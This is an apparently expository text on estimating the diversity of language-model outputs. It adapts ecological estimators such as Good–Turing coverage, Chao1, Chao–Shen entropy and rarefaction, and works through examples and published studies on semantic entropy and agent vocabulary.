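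A classifier's accuracy on pairs of outputs can be a poor guide to its accuracy on counts. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark that counts distinct answers, trained an equivalence classifier on 1,000 pairs labelled by people. Liu and colleagues report that it agrees with human labels on 79% of held-out pairs and on 88% of 100 pairs from another dataset. Even a much better classifier could distort a comparison. Suppose it wrongly matches 2% of pairs of different answers, and that these errors are independent. When Narrow's fifth answer first appears, the greedy algorithm compares it with four others and has an 8% chance of wrongly merging it with one of them. When Wide's 41st answer first appears, there are 40 comparisons and a 55% chance of a wrong merge. The classifier would therefore hide far more of Wide's categories than Narrow's. Real errors are concentrated on similar answers, so the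 figures will vary, but the most diverse model has the most opportunities for false merges.

### How granularity changes the counts

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times for one way to waste less food at home, and gets these replies:

| Reply | Times |
|---|---|
| Freeze leftovers. | 3 |
| Put leftovers in the freezer. | 1 |
| Freeze leftovers in dated portions. | 1 |
| Freeze bread before it goes stale. | 1 |
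| Plan the week's meals. | 2 |
| Write a shopping list. | 1 |
| Compost vegetable peelings. | 1 |

Sorting by exact match gives seven categories. Sorting by mutual entailment merges the first two rows but keeps the dated portions separate, because advice to freeze leftovers does not entail advice to date them. A person grouping the replies by their main advice would probably put all three rows together. A coarser scheme might have only freezing, planning and composting as categories.

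| Rule | Categories | Singletons (f1) | Doubletons (f2) | Plug-in Hill number, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Mutual entailment | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Same main advice | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Same broad strategy | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |

The number of categories falls by a little over half from the finest rule to the coarsest, but the number of singletons falls by four-fifths. This affects estimates of unseen categories, which rely mainly on singletons and *doubletons* (categories seen exactly twice). None of the four rules is wrong in itself. The evaluator should choose one before seeing the results, apply it to every model, and repeat the comparison with a finer or coarser rule.

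### Wording and strategy

In mathematics, common diversity measures often track how a solution is written rather than how it solves the problem. Lee and colleagues counted two correct solutions as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. They then tested five existing measures, including overlap of word sequences and distance between embeddings. Given two sets of four solutions, a good measure should score the set with more approaches higher. The measures did this reasonably well when the sets had one and two approaches, but much worse when they had two and three, or three and four.

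Solutions to the same problem share much of their text, such as restated conditions, which hides differences in approach. Conversely, small changes in wording or notation made solutions with the same approach less similar than solutions with different approaches. No similarity threshold can sort such solutions correctly, because a threshold works only if solutions in the same category are more similar than solutions in different categories.

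The gap can reverse an experiment's conclusion. Lee and colleagues trained a small model with a method that rewards correct solutions for differing in wording. Textual diversity held up during training, but the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.52, compared with 1.79 after ordinary training with no diversity reward. When they instead rewarded the model for the number of approaches a judge found, diversity fell by 18% according to that judge and by 38% according to an independent one. A judge used to train a model is therefore a poor choice for evaluating it.

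Where experts have already catalogued the possible answers, the evaluator can start from their list. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares models' mathematical strategies with a reference set from AoPS, an online community for mathematics problems, to see which known strategies a model never used. The study separately counts valid strategies that are missing from the reference set.

### False singletons

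A false singleton is an output that appears to belong to a new category because of an error. Microbiologists know this problem well because they identify microbes in soil or water by sequencing DNA, and a copying or reading error can make a common organism look like a new one that occurs only once. Willis (2016), in *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons*, concludes that estimating richness "without a reliable singleton count is essentially impossible".

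With language models, false singletons come from garbled outputs and from sorting rules that split categories too readily. Larger samples normally reduce sampling bias, but they make this error worse. Suppose a rule wrongly puts 2% of outputs into separate categories, one for each output. In 100 draws from Narrow, this adds two false singletons on average, so the table shows about seven categories when there are five. In 1,000 draws, it adds 20 on average, so the table shows about 25.

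Deleting all singletons is not a solution, because many are real and the sample would look complete without them. Willis treats overly aggressive filtering as an error too. The PyCon DE talk used an entropy-based measure, which limited the effect of singletons by giving one-off statements little weight, but an evaluator interested in rare behaviour has to check them.

The standard check is duplicate labelling, in which two people independently sort the same outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Lee and colleagues collected two human labels for each of 80 pairs of solutions. The labels agreed for 80% of the pairs, whereas guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, because half the pairs had been chosen as matches. Agreement was 91% for algebra but 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, which suggests that the categories were less clear in those subjects. The model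 they used as a judge matched the final human labels 85% of the time, and it disagreed with the human labels on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both people had agreed. Their conclusions did not change when they repeated the analysis with a judge from a different company.

A random subset of outputs may contain few singletons, so it is worth having a second person compare every singleton with all the existing categories. If that person moves 6 of 20 singletons into larger categories, the evaluator should run the later calculations with both 20 and 14 singletons. The second person should also look for different answers within a sample of the larger categories, because checking only singletons would miss answers that were wrongly merged.

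A second batch of outputs provides further evidence of whether a rare category is real. Willis distinguishes organisms that appear only once across all repeated samples from those that appear once in each of several samples, which biologists are more reluctant to discard. Likewise, an odd answer that reappears in a new batch is probably a real category. One that doesn't reappear may be an error or a rare answer.

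### Filtering by quality

Random text is extremely diverse, so evaluators often discard outputs that are incoherent or incorrect. Which outputs they discard depends on the question. For example, a refusal is a failed output in a story-writing test but an essential category in a safety test.

Filtering out invalid outputs creates unequal sample sizes even when the evaluator requests the same number of outputs from each model. Suppose two models choose evenly among the same 50 answers when their output is valid, but the first produces valid output 90% of the time and the second 30%. Fifty requests to each yield about 45 valid outputs from the first, containing about 30 different answers, and 15 from the second, containing about 13. The first model therefore appears more than twice as diverse, although the two differ only in how often their output is valid.

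Whether this is a problem depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who will make 50 requests and keep whatever works should compare 30 with 13, but someone who wants to compare the range of valid answers needs the same number of valid outputs from each model. To get this, Lee and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem and calculated the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions. They had to exclude problems that some versions of the model rarely solved, so their result applies only to problems that every version solved often enough.

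In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts, each of which specified a function's inputs but not what it should do. They drew 32 programs per prompt from models in the Llama family. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result, and they counted two valid programs as equivalent if they gave the same results on every test. This method needs no judge, but it also counts programs as equivalent when they differ only on untested inputs.

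Their main score is the share of pairs of outputs that count as different. They preferred this to dividing the number of distinct programs by the number sampled, because that ratio, like Narrow's count per draw, would depend on the size of the valid subset. Two invalid programs count as the same, but a valid program and an invalid one count as different. A model whose working programs all behave identically would therefore score about 0.18 if 10% of its programs worked and 0.5 if half did, although its working programs would be no more varied in the second case.

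Shypula and colleagues compared models trained on example answers with models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. The models with reinforcement learning scored 2.49 standard deviations higher on diversity when all outputs were included, but 3.12 lower when only valid programs were. Reinforcement learning had made valid programs more repetitive, but also so much more common that the overall score rose. The pattern was similar for 100 creative-writing prompts, where a language model judged both similarity and quality. Reinforcement learning reduced diversity before the adjustment for quality and increased it afterwards.

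These results support the claim that reinforcement learning gives more usable variety from a fixed number of requests. They do not show that it widens the range of valid programs a model can write, and the comparison of valid programs alone suggests the opposite. The advantage may also depend on sampling 32 programs per prompt, since a model that repeats itself more could fall behind as the number of requests grows. Shypula and colleagues raise a similar question about model size and call for larger samples to find out whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

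## Correcting diversity estimates for categories not yet seen

The category counts in a sample contain evidence about the categories not yet seen. Statisticians use this evidence to correct plug-in estimates, but the corrections work much better for some orders of diversity than for others. This section's running example is a sample of 20 answers to one prompt, which fall into eight categories with counts 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Four categories are singletons, seen once (f1 = 4), and two are doubletons, seen twice (f2 = 2).

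### Why singletons reveal the unseen

Alan Turing worked out the central idea while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, when he needed the frequencies of code elements that were rare or had not yet appeared. He never published it, but he let his assistant I. J. Good do so after the war. Chao (2016), in *My Entropy ‘Pearl’*, describes their result as contrary to most people's intuition, because a sample can be used to estimate well how incomplete it is.

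If we set aside one of the 20 answers, its category is missing from the other 19 exactly when that answer is a singleton. Because the draws are independent, any of the 20 answers was equally likely to come last. The share of singletons, which is 4/20 or 20% in this sample, therefore estimates how often the last draw produces a new category.

The algebra gives the same result. A category with probability pᵢ is a singleton with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all categories and dividing by n gives

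expected value of f1/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the expected total probability of the categories that do not appear in n − 1 draws. The Good–Turing estimate of sample coverage is therefore 1 − f1/n, or 0.80 for the 20 answers.

Because the formula describes n − 1 draws, it slightly underestimates the coverage of all n. Anne Chao and Lou Jost proposed a refinement, which Chao and colleagues give as

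coverage ≈ 1 − (f1/n) × (n − 1)f1 / ((n − 1)f1 + 2f2)

The extra factor estimates the chance that a category missing from the first n − 1 draws is also missing from the nth. In the example, the factor is 76/80, or 0.95, which raises the estimated coverage to 0.81.

The factor relies on another of Turing and Good's results, about the probabilities of rare categories. A plug-in estimate gives every singleton a probability of 1/n, which is usually too high. Chiu and Chao (2016) state the rule in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*. Categories seen r times have an average probability of about (r + 1)f₍ᵣ₊₁₎/(n fᵣ), where fᵣ is the number of categories seen r times. For singletons this is 2f2/(n f1). A hundred draws from Tailed contain 30.4 singletons and 7.6 doubletons on average, for which the rule gives a probability of 0.005. This is the correct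 value, and half the plug-in estimate of 0.01.

Coverage estimates are accurate even when most categories are missing. After 100 draws from Tailed, the true coverage averages 69.7% and the Good–Turing estimate averages 69.6%, although the sample contains only about 40 of the 101 categories.

### A lower bound on richness

Estimating how many categories share the missing probability is harder. The most widely used method is Chao1, which Chao published in 1984. Suppose that all the rare categories have the same small probability p. The number of singletons is then about np times the number of unseen categories, and twice the number of doubletons is about np times the number of singletons. Combining the two relations eliminates np and leaves f1²/(2f2) as the number of unseen categories. Chao1 adds this to the number of categories observed, with a small adjustment for sample size:

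Chao1 = observed categories + ((n − 1)/n) × f1²/(2f2)

For the 20 answers, this is 8 + 0.95 × 16/4, or 11.8.

Rare categories seldom all have the same probability. When they differ, the unseen ones tend to be rarer than the singletons, and there are more of them than the formula predicts. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Translated from their setting of traps and survey plots to single draws, the inequality is

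[Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] × [Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²] ≥ [Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹]²

The first bracket is the expected number of unseen categories. The other two are the expected numbers of doubletons and singletons, apart from factors that depend only on n. Rearranging gives the Chao1 formula as a lower bound. The bound applies to expected counts, so the estimate from a particular sample can still be too high by chance.

The gap between the bound and the true richness depends on the tail. Tailed is an ideal case because its rare answers are equally likely. Putting the expected counts for 100 draws into the formula gives 101, the correct richness. If a model instead has 50 answers with probability 0.01 each and 500 with probability 0.001 each, a sample of 100 contains about 79 of its 550 answers. The formula then gives about 255, which is much closer than 79 but still less than half the true number.

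Chao and Colwell's version also works for models that answer in lists, if the evaluator uses the number of lists as the sample size. Categories that appear on exactly one list then replace singletons, and categories that appear on exactly two replace doubletons.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Improved nonparametric lower bound of species richness*, argue that when many species are almost undetectable, an accurate lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate estimate of the total number of species.

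### Estimating entropy

Unlike the Simpson index, entropy has no unbiased estimator for samples of a fixed size. Averaging any estimator over all possible samples of n draws gives a polynomial in the category probabilities. Entropy contains logarithms, so no polynomial can equal it for every distribution.

*On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (Grassberger, 2021) presents an apparent exception. Its estimator has a separate parameter for each category and is unbiased if each parameter equals (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the category's probability. In Grassberger's test on 100 million samples of three fair coin tosses, setting every parameter to 1 gave an average of 1.000 bits, the correct value, compared with 0.689 for the plug-in estimate. But 1 is the right setting only for a probability of one half. As Grassberger acknowledges, finding the right settings in general requires knowing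 the distribution, and the entropy could then be computed directly.

The simplest practical correction is Miller–Madow. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives it as the plug-in entropy plus (k − 1)/(2n), where k is usually the number of categories observed and n is the sample size. For the 20 answers, the correction adds 7/40 to the plug-in entropy of 1.748, giving 1.923. This raises the Hill number of order 1 from 5.7 to 6.8. The correction works well when the sample is much larger than the number of categories. When the sample misses many categories, k is too small and so is the correction. For example, if ten outputs from Wide are all different, Miller–Madow gives an effective number of 15.7 when the true value is 50. Paninski warns that estimates can remain badly biased after such a "bias correction".

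The Chao–Shen estimator, published by Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen in 2003, uses sample coverage. It first multiplies every observed frequency p̂ᵢ by the estimated coverage C, which leaves some probability for unseen categories. It then divides each category's contribution by the chance that a sample of this size would include such a category:

entropy ≈ −Σ Cp̂ᵢ ln(Cp̂ᵢ) / (1 − (1 − Cp̂ᵢ)ⁿ)

In the example, a singleton's frequency falls from 0.05 to 0.04. A category with that frequency has a 56% chance of appearing in twenty draws, so each singleton counts as 1.8 categories. The most common answer is almost certain to appear, so it counts as one. The total entropy is 2.088, which converts to an effective number of 8.1.

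Chao, Wang and Jost (2013), in *Entropy and the species accumulation curve*, start from the rate at which sampling finds new categories. Since −ln p equals the infinite sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, entropy can be written as

entropy = Σ (1/k) × (expected unseen probability after k draws)

A sample of n outputs provides unbiased estimates of all the terms up to k = n − 1. The estimator extrapolates the later terms using f1 and f2. For the 20 answers, the first 19 terms add up to 1.94 and the extrapolation adds 0.12, giving an effective number of 7.8. Chao reports that this estimator generally outperformed all the existing ones in simulations that she and her co-authors ran themselves.

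An evaluator who does not fix the sample size in advance can use the same sum to avoid bias. The evaluator draws one output and then keeps drawing until its category comes up again. If this happens on the Nth further draw, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) equals the entropy on average (the sum is zero if N is 1). Each run gives a very noisy estimate, so the evaluator would have to average many runs. The average number of further draws per run equals the model's richness, which is 101 for Tailed and could be very large for a model with a long tail of odd outputs.

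### Order 2 and the complete example

Order 2 is the easiest case because the Simpson index is itself a polynomial. If xᵢ is the number of outputs in category i, then

unbiased Simpson index = Σ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The unbiased estimate of Simpson's index is the share of pairs of outputs that fall in the same category, with no output paired with itself. The 20 answers form 190 pairs, of which 36 match, so the estimate is 0.189, against a plug-in value of 0.23. The Hill number of order 2 is the reciprocal of the index, so it rises from 4.3 to 5.3. Taking the reciprocal brings back a little bias, but Chao and colleagues describe the result as nearly unbiased for large samples. They extend the method to higher whole-number orders by counting matching triples, quadruples and so on.

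The table gives all the estimates for the example. In the last column, a sorting error has split one of the two doubletons into two singletons, so f1 is 6 and f2 is 1.

| Estimate | Original counts | One doubleton split |
|---|---|---|
| Sample coverage, Good–Turing | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Sample coverage, refined | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Order 0, observed | 8 | 9 |
| Order 0, Chao1 | 11.8 | 26.1 |
| Order 1, plug-in | 5.7 | 6.2 |
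| Order 1, Miller–Madow | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Order 1, Chao–Wang–Jost | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Order 1, Chao–Shen | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Order 2, plug-in | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Order 2, from matching pairs | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Misplacing one answer out of 20 more than doubles Chao1. The error raises f1² from 16 to 36 and halves f2, so the estimated number of unseen categories grows 4.5-fold. The order-2 estimate hardly changes, because the error removes only one of the 36 matching pairs. The order-1 estimate changes more than the order-2 estimate but less than Chao1. The two estimators that rely most on singletons change the most.

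### Replacing an unreliable singleton count

Chiu and Chao devised a correction for data with too many false singletons, which in their case came from DNA sequencing errors. They discard the observed number of singletons and predict it from the numbers of categories seen two, three and four times:

predicted f1 = 2f2²/(3f3) + 2f2 × (f2/(3f3) − f3/(4f4))

This formula uses the same reasoning as Chao1, shifted up by one count. Chao1 uses the numbers of categories seen once and twice to find a minimum for the number never seen. The first term of this formula uses the numbers seen two and three times to find a minimum for the number seen once, and the second term corrects for how much that minimum falls short.

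Suppose a large sample contains 60 singletons, 20 categories seen twice, 12 seen three times and 8 seen four times. The formula predicts about 29 singletons. Chao1 would add about 90 unseen categories with the observed 60 singletons, but about 22 with the predicted 29. Chiu and Chao suggest that a large gap between the observed and predicted numbers is a sign of errors. The formula does not work for the 20 answers, because no category has exactly three of them, so f3 is zero.

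The correction also assumes that only the singletons are wrong. A sorting rule that consistently separates short answers from long ones would create false categories with two, three or more outputs, which would distort the prediction.

Willis is more pessimistic about estimating the number of species without a reliable singleton count, and supports this with a simulation of 5,000 species. With correct counts, Chao1's typical error was 6 species. Doubling the number of singletons raised the error to 264, and deleting 80% of them raised it to 163. Willis's own method, which also predicts the singletons from the higher counts, had an error of about 83 in all three cases.

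This was an easy test, because each species appeared about five times on average and only about 33 of the 5,000 were missing from a typical sample. Willis's method prevented the worst errors, but its error was still more than twice the number of missing species. She did not test Chiu and Chao's formula. An evaluator with doubtful singletons would usually learn more from checking them by hand than from either method.

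### What goes wrong in very small samples

All these corrections depend on repeated answers, which small samples may not have. Ten draws from Wide are all different 38% of the time, and the estimated Hill number of order 2 is then infinite. Because all ten answers in these samples are singletons, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is zero, and the Chao–Shen formula requires dividing zero by zero. The true coverage is 20%, since each sample contains ten of 50 equally likely answers.

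Chao1 still gives a number for these samples, but the number means very little. McCabe and colleagues describe estimators that use doubletons as undefined when a sample has none. Chao and colleagues handle that case by replacing f1²/(2f2) with f1(f1 − 1)/2, which gives 50.5 for ten different answers. This is close to Wide's 50 categories only by coincidence, because any ten different answers give 50.5, the highest value Chao1 can produce from a sample of ten. Ten draws from a model with 5,000 equally likely categories are all different 99% of the time, so they would almost always give the same estimate.

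Small samples can also look complete when they are not. If a model refuses a request 98% of the time, ten draws will all be refusals in 82% of cases. Such a sample has no singletons, so the corrected estimates are 100% for coverage, 1 for richness and 0 for entropy, even though the model sometimes complies.

### Semantic entropy from ten answers

Hallucination researchers regularly use samples this small to estimate semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. They can weight the groups by the model's token probabilities if these are available. Otherwise they use each group's share of the answers, which gives an ordinary plug-in estimate.

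McCabe and colleagues tested how much bias corrections help at the usual sample size of ten, using four sets of questions and five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Questions in HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 have one correct answer, while those in BioASQ, a biomedical set, have up to 15. The fourth set, POTATO, contains 131 questions with several correct answers, such as one that asks for a piece by Beethoven. Since a model's true semantic entropy is unknown, they used as a reference the value computed from 100 answers with token probabilities.

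They compared the plug-in and Chao–Shen estimates with their own hybrid, which starts with two estimates of richness. The first divides the number of observed categories by the Good–Turing coverage. The second treats the answers as a network, weights each link by a classifier's score for how strongly the two answers entail each other, and approximates the number of separate clusters. The hybrid normally uses the larger estimate, but it uses the network estimate when every answer is a singleton. It then replaces the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula with the number of observed categories divided by the chosen richness estimate.

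The table shows the mean squared error of each method with ten answers, averaged over the five models.

| Questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and question set, but its errors are still large. On BioASQ, the square root of its error is 0.88. Assuming natural logarithms, this corresponds to being off by a factor of 2.4 in the effective number of categories, compared with 3.8 for the plug-in estimate.

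The reference may also be too low. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each additional ten answers added little new information. But an estimate can level off like this long before it reaches the true value. For Tailed, going from 90 to 100 draws raises the average plug-in entropy by only 0.04, yet the average is still 0.50 below the true 3.00. McCabe and colleagues note that using token probabilities does not remove this bias.

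A reference that is too low probably does not change the ranking of the plug-in and hybrid estimates. Both were usually below the reference, with the plug-in estimate further below, so a higher reference would increase the plug-in estimate's error more. A low reference could affect a comparison between the hybrid and a method that gives higher values, because a method that found the true entropy would appear to overestimate it. This test also cannot detect most sorting errors, because the same classifier sorted the answers for both the estimates and the reference. On a sample of POTATO answers, the classifier agreed with a person's groupings for 85% to 89% of pairs.

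Another problem is that coverage is defined as the share of categories observed, which equals sample coverage only when all categories are equally likely. This mistake doesn't affect the entropy when the hybrid uses its Good–Turing estimate of richness. The hybrid divides the number of observed categories by coverage to get richness, then divides the same number by richness to get coverage back, so its entropy is the same as Chao–Shen's. The richness estimate is still wrong for uneven distributions. For Tailed, the expected counts after 100 draws give a richness of about 58 by this method, compared with 101 by Chao1.

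The mistake does affect entropy when the hybrid uses the network estimate. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and each of 100 others 0.01% of the time, and ten draws all produce the common answer. If an evaluator knew that the richness was 101 and put it into the hybrid formula, the estimated entropy would be 0.48, nearly five times the true value of 0.10. A more accurate richness estimate can therefore make the entropy estimate less accurate. McCabe and colleagues found three POTATO questions on which the hybrid gave about ten times the reference value. In each case, a very rare category happened to appear among the first ten answers.

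### Better estimates and better detection

*Mind the Unseen Mass* develops this approach further with an estimator called SHADE. SHADE also combines a coverage-based estimate of richness with one based on a network of answers, but how it combines them depends on the estimated coverage. When coverage is high, it takes an average weighted mostly toward the coverage-based estimate. When coverage is low, it gives a value slightly above the larger of the two estimates.

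The test used four models and five sets of questions, with 100 answers per question as the reference. With five answers, SHADE's estimate of the number of categories was wrong by 2.86 on average, compared with 3.52 for an earlier hybrid and 4.18 for counting the categories seen. With ten answers, the errors were 3.01, 3.06 and 3.65, so SHADE was barely better than the earlier hybrid. Its lead was larger again with 50 answers, when the errors were 1.14, 1.38 and 1.54.

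These errors measure how well each method predicts the number of categories found by sorting 100 answers, not richness. For Tailed, 100 answers contain about 40 categories, so an estimator that gave the correct richness of 101 would appear wrong by about 61. SHADE's final step adds (k − 1)/(2n) to the estimated number of categories. This is the Miller–Madow correction for entropy, and there is no clear reason to apply it to a count, though it always adds less than half a category.

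More accurate estimates did not reliably improve hallucination detection. With five answers, the chance that a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one averaged 0.694 for SHADE and 0.671 for plug-in entropy. With ten answers, SHADE stayed at 0.694, while plug-in entropy rose to 0.705 and the category count scored 0.701. In McCabe and colleagues' tests, the Chao–Shen correction did not clearly improve detection over the plug-in estimate, although their hybrid did better than both.

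Detecting wrong answers requires only that they tend to get higher diversity scores than right ones, and a biased estimator can achieve this if its bias is similar across questions. Even an accurate estimate can misclassify answers, because a model can be consistently wrong or give varied answers that are all correct. An evaluator who wants to flag doubtful answers should therefore choose an estimator by how well it detects errors. Claiming that one model is twice as diverse as another requires accurate estimates.

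### The limit on estimating richness

No estimator can overcome the lack of information about very rare categories. Haegeman and colleagues, whose soil sample was consistent with 10,000, 100,000 or one million species, explain that categories with probabilities well below 1/n affect the expected counts in a sample of n almost entirely through their combined probability. Dividing that probability among a thousand times as many categories leaves the expected counts practically unchanged. They use 1/(50n) as the threshold for this effect, or 0.002% for a sample of 1,000 outputs.

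They propose reporting the range of diversities that the data allow. The lower end assumes that unseen species are about as rare as the rarest observed ones, which gives Chao1 at order 0. The upper end assumes that each unseen species has only one individual. The two ends are far apart at order 0, draw closer as the order increases and meet at order 2. In a simulated community of a million species, a sample of 100 brought them close together at orders above 1. That community was easy to measure at those orders because its most common species made up about 60% of the population. Ten draws from a model with evenly spread outputs, such as Wide, are too few for a good estimate even at order 2.

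The upper estimate of richness depends on population size, since a forest or a gram of soil cannot contain more species than organisms. A language model has no finite population of outputs, so the same formula gives an infinite upper estimate whenever a category appears exactly once in the sample.

Comparisons of estimated richness have the same weakness. In the simulation where Chao1 misranked communities by richness, its ranking matched their true order-1 and order-2 diversity. A model with a higher Chao1 estimate than another may simply have more categories common enough to appear in the sample.

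An evaluator can still make useful claims about unseen behaviour. Suppose 1,000 responses to harmful requests, drawn at random from a fixed set of prompts, fall into 40 categories, with 6 singletons and 3 doubletons. The estimated chance that the next response belongs to a new category is 0.6%, and the Chao1 estimate is 46 categories. If the singletons are real, the evaluator can reasonably report that the model probably has at least 46 categories of response. It would be wrong to report that testing has found 87% of the model's categories, because 46 is an estimated minimum and the total could be far larger.

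The 0.6% is the more useful figure for predicting deployment behavior. If users send similar requests and the model and settings stay the same, about 6,000 of the next million responses will fall outside the 40 known categories. We can't tell from the sample whether those responses will belong to six new categories or six thousand, or how harmful they will be.

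## Comparing two models at equal sample size or equal coverage

An evaluator can compare two models by estimating what their samples would contain at the same size or the same sample coverage. This requires much less guesswork about very rare categories than estimating how many categories each model can produce. However, the result describes the models only at that level of sampling, and their ranking may be different at another.

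### Rarefaction to equal sample size

Suppose an evaluator has 20 outputs from one model and 10 from another. *Rarefaction* computes the diversity expected in a smaller random subsample. Here, it gives the average number of categories in a random subsample of 10 of the first model's 20 outputs.

Many programs draw subsamples at random and average the results, but Hurlbert published an exact formula in 1971. A category with x outputs is absent from a subsample of m only if all m come from the other n − x outputs. If choose(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

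expected categories in m outputs = observed categories − Σ choose(n − xᵢ, m) / choose(n, m)

The 20 answers from the previous section fall into eight categories, with counts 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A subsample of ten misses each singleton 50% of the time, each doubleton 24% of the time, the category with four answers 4% of the time, and the largest category almost never. These chances add up to an average of 2.5 missing categories, so ten answers would contain 5.5 on average. The formula averages over all 184,756 possible subsamples, so subsampling adds no random error. Lee and colleagues calculated the same kind of quantity from larger sets, the expected number of approaches in 16 correct solutions.

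Chao and colleagues extend the method to other orders. They calculate how many categories should appear exactly k times in the subsample:

expected categories appearing k times = Σ choose(xᵢ, k) × choose(n − xᵢ, m − k) / choose(n, m)

They then apply the Hill number formula to these expected counts, giving each such category a frequency of k/m. For a subsample of ten from the 20 answers, this gives 4.5 at order 1 and 3.7 at order 2. A program that averages the Hill numbers of many random subsamples will give slightly different values at these orders. At order 2, for example, the average of several numbers' reciprocals generally differs from the reciprocal of the numbers' average. With expected counts, the Hill number of order 2 is the exact reciprocal of the Simpson index at every sample size.

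An evaluator can also compare models at order 2 without rarefaction, because the share of matching pairs is unbiased at any sample size. The comparison can therefore use every output, even with 100 from one model and 1,000 from the other. *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index* (Tiffeau-Mayer, 2024) gives an unbiased formula for the sampling variance of each estimate.

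### Rarefying the vocabulary of AI agents

In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) applied rarefaction to Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents write the posts. Several times a day in April and May 2026, her software collected up to 750 posts and computed the entropy of the words in their titles and opening lines. Every usable April collection had the full 750 posts, but some in May had far fewer. Across the 110 May collections, the correlation between entropy and the number of posts was 0.94.

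Kopteva then recomputed the entropy from random draws of 703 words per collection. Its correlation with sample size changed from 0.94 to −0.47, while the rank correlation was 0.01. The negative value was due to six collections with 300 posts or fewer, and without them the correlation was 0.31. With draws of 5,000 words, which excluded the five smallest collections, both correlations were slightly above 0.3. Rarefaction therefore weakened the dependence on sample size without clearly removing it. Since nearly all the collections had 750 posts, the remaining correlation depends on the very few collections of other sizes.

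Whether raw entropy was higher or lower in May than in April depended on whether Kopteva included the six small collections. It was 0.035 bits lower in May with them and 0.050 bits higher without them. After rarefaction, entropy was lower in May either way, by 0.160 bits with the six collections and 0.172 bits without them.

The software stored counts for only the 200 most common words in each collection, so the rarefied entropy excludes the rest of the vocabulary. It averaged 6.30 bits in April and 6.14 in May, equivalent to 79 and 70 equally common words. Raw entropy was about 10.9 bits, equivalent to nearly 2,000 equally common words. Kopteva's data therefore support the claim that the agents used their most common words less evenly in May, but cannot show whether their whole vocabulary shrank.

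The cut-off also interferes with the correction for sample size. A small collection has a smaller vocabulary, so its 200 most common words include more of its rare ones. Kopteva also drew words with replacement, but the exact formula assumes subsampling without replacement. Her smallest collection had only 703 stored words, and redrawing 703 words from it would miss some of them by chance. Storing the full counts would have avoided both problems.

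### What equal sample size leaves wrong

Rarefaction makes samples equal in size, but comparing equal-sized samples can still rank models in the wrong order by richness. When both models are rarefied to 100 outputs, Wide has 43.4 categories and Tailed has 40.4. At 200 outputs, Tailed has more, with 64.3 categories to Wide's 49.1.

Both samples contain 100 answers, but the one from Wide is more complete. Expected sample coverage is 87% for Wide and 70% for Tailed, so Tailed is still producing new answers more than twice as fast as Wide.

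The richness ranking of two real communities can also reverse with sample size. Schloss (2023), in *Waste not, want not*, compared two large pools of bacterial DNA sequences, one from human faeces and one from the ocean. In subsamples of about 3.6 million sequences, the faecal pool had 1,560 types of bacteria on average and the ocean pool had 1,335. In subsamples of 1,000 sequences, the ocean pool appeared richer by 44 types, and at 50,000 it appeared richer by 6. Schloss also simulated experiments that compared mixtures of the two pools. Small samples gave statistically significant differences in richness more often than large ones, but in the wrong direction.

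### Standardizing by coverage

In 2010 the paleontologist John Alroy and the ecologist Lou Jost independently proposed comparing samples at equal coverage instead of equal size. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) derives exact formulas for this. Alroy's method, shareholder quorum subsampling, uses an algorithm instead, but *Persistent body size bias in the fossil record* (Lindholm and Close, 2025) describes the two methods as essentially equivalent.

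The evaluator needs to know the coverage that a sample would have had at a smaller size. For a subsample of m outputs, where m is less than n, the estimate is

coverage at m outputs ≈ 1 − Σ (xᵢ/n) × choose(n − xᵢ, m) / choose(n − 1, m)

For the 20 answers, the estimated coverage is 0.69 at ten outputs and, by the refined estimate, 0.81 for the full sample. To compare this model with another at a coverage of 0.69, the evaluator would find the sample size at which the other model reaches 0.69, then rarefy the first model's sample to ten outputs and the other's to that size.

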